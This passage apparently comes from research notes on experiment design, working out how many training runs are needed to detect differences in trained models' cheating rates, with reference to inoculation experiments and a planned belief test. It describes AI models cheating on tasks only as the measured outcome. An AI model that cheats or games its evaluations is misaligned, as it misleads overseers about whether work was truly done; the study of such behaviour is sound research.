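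The number of training runs matters more than the number of attempts per run. Three hundred attempts measure a single model's cheating rate to within about six percentage points, but two models trained the same way can differ by far more, as the inoculation experiments showed. If the standard deviation between runs is 15 points, then with five runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 9.5 points, which is too large to detect a 10-point effect. Eighteen runs per version would reduce the standard error to 5 points. That would take 36 training runs in total, and the belief test would need another 72 fine-tunes for one feature and one pair of parties.
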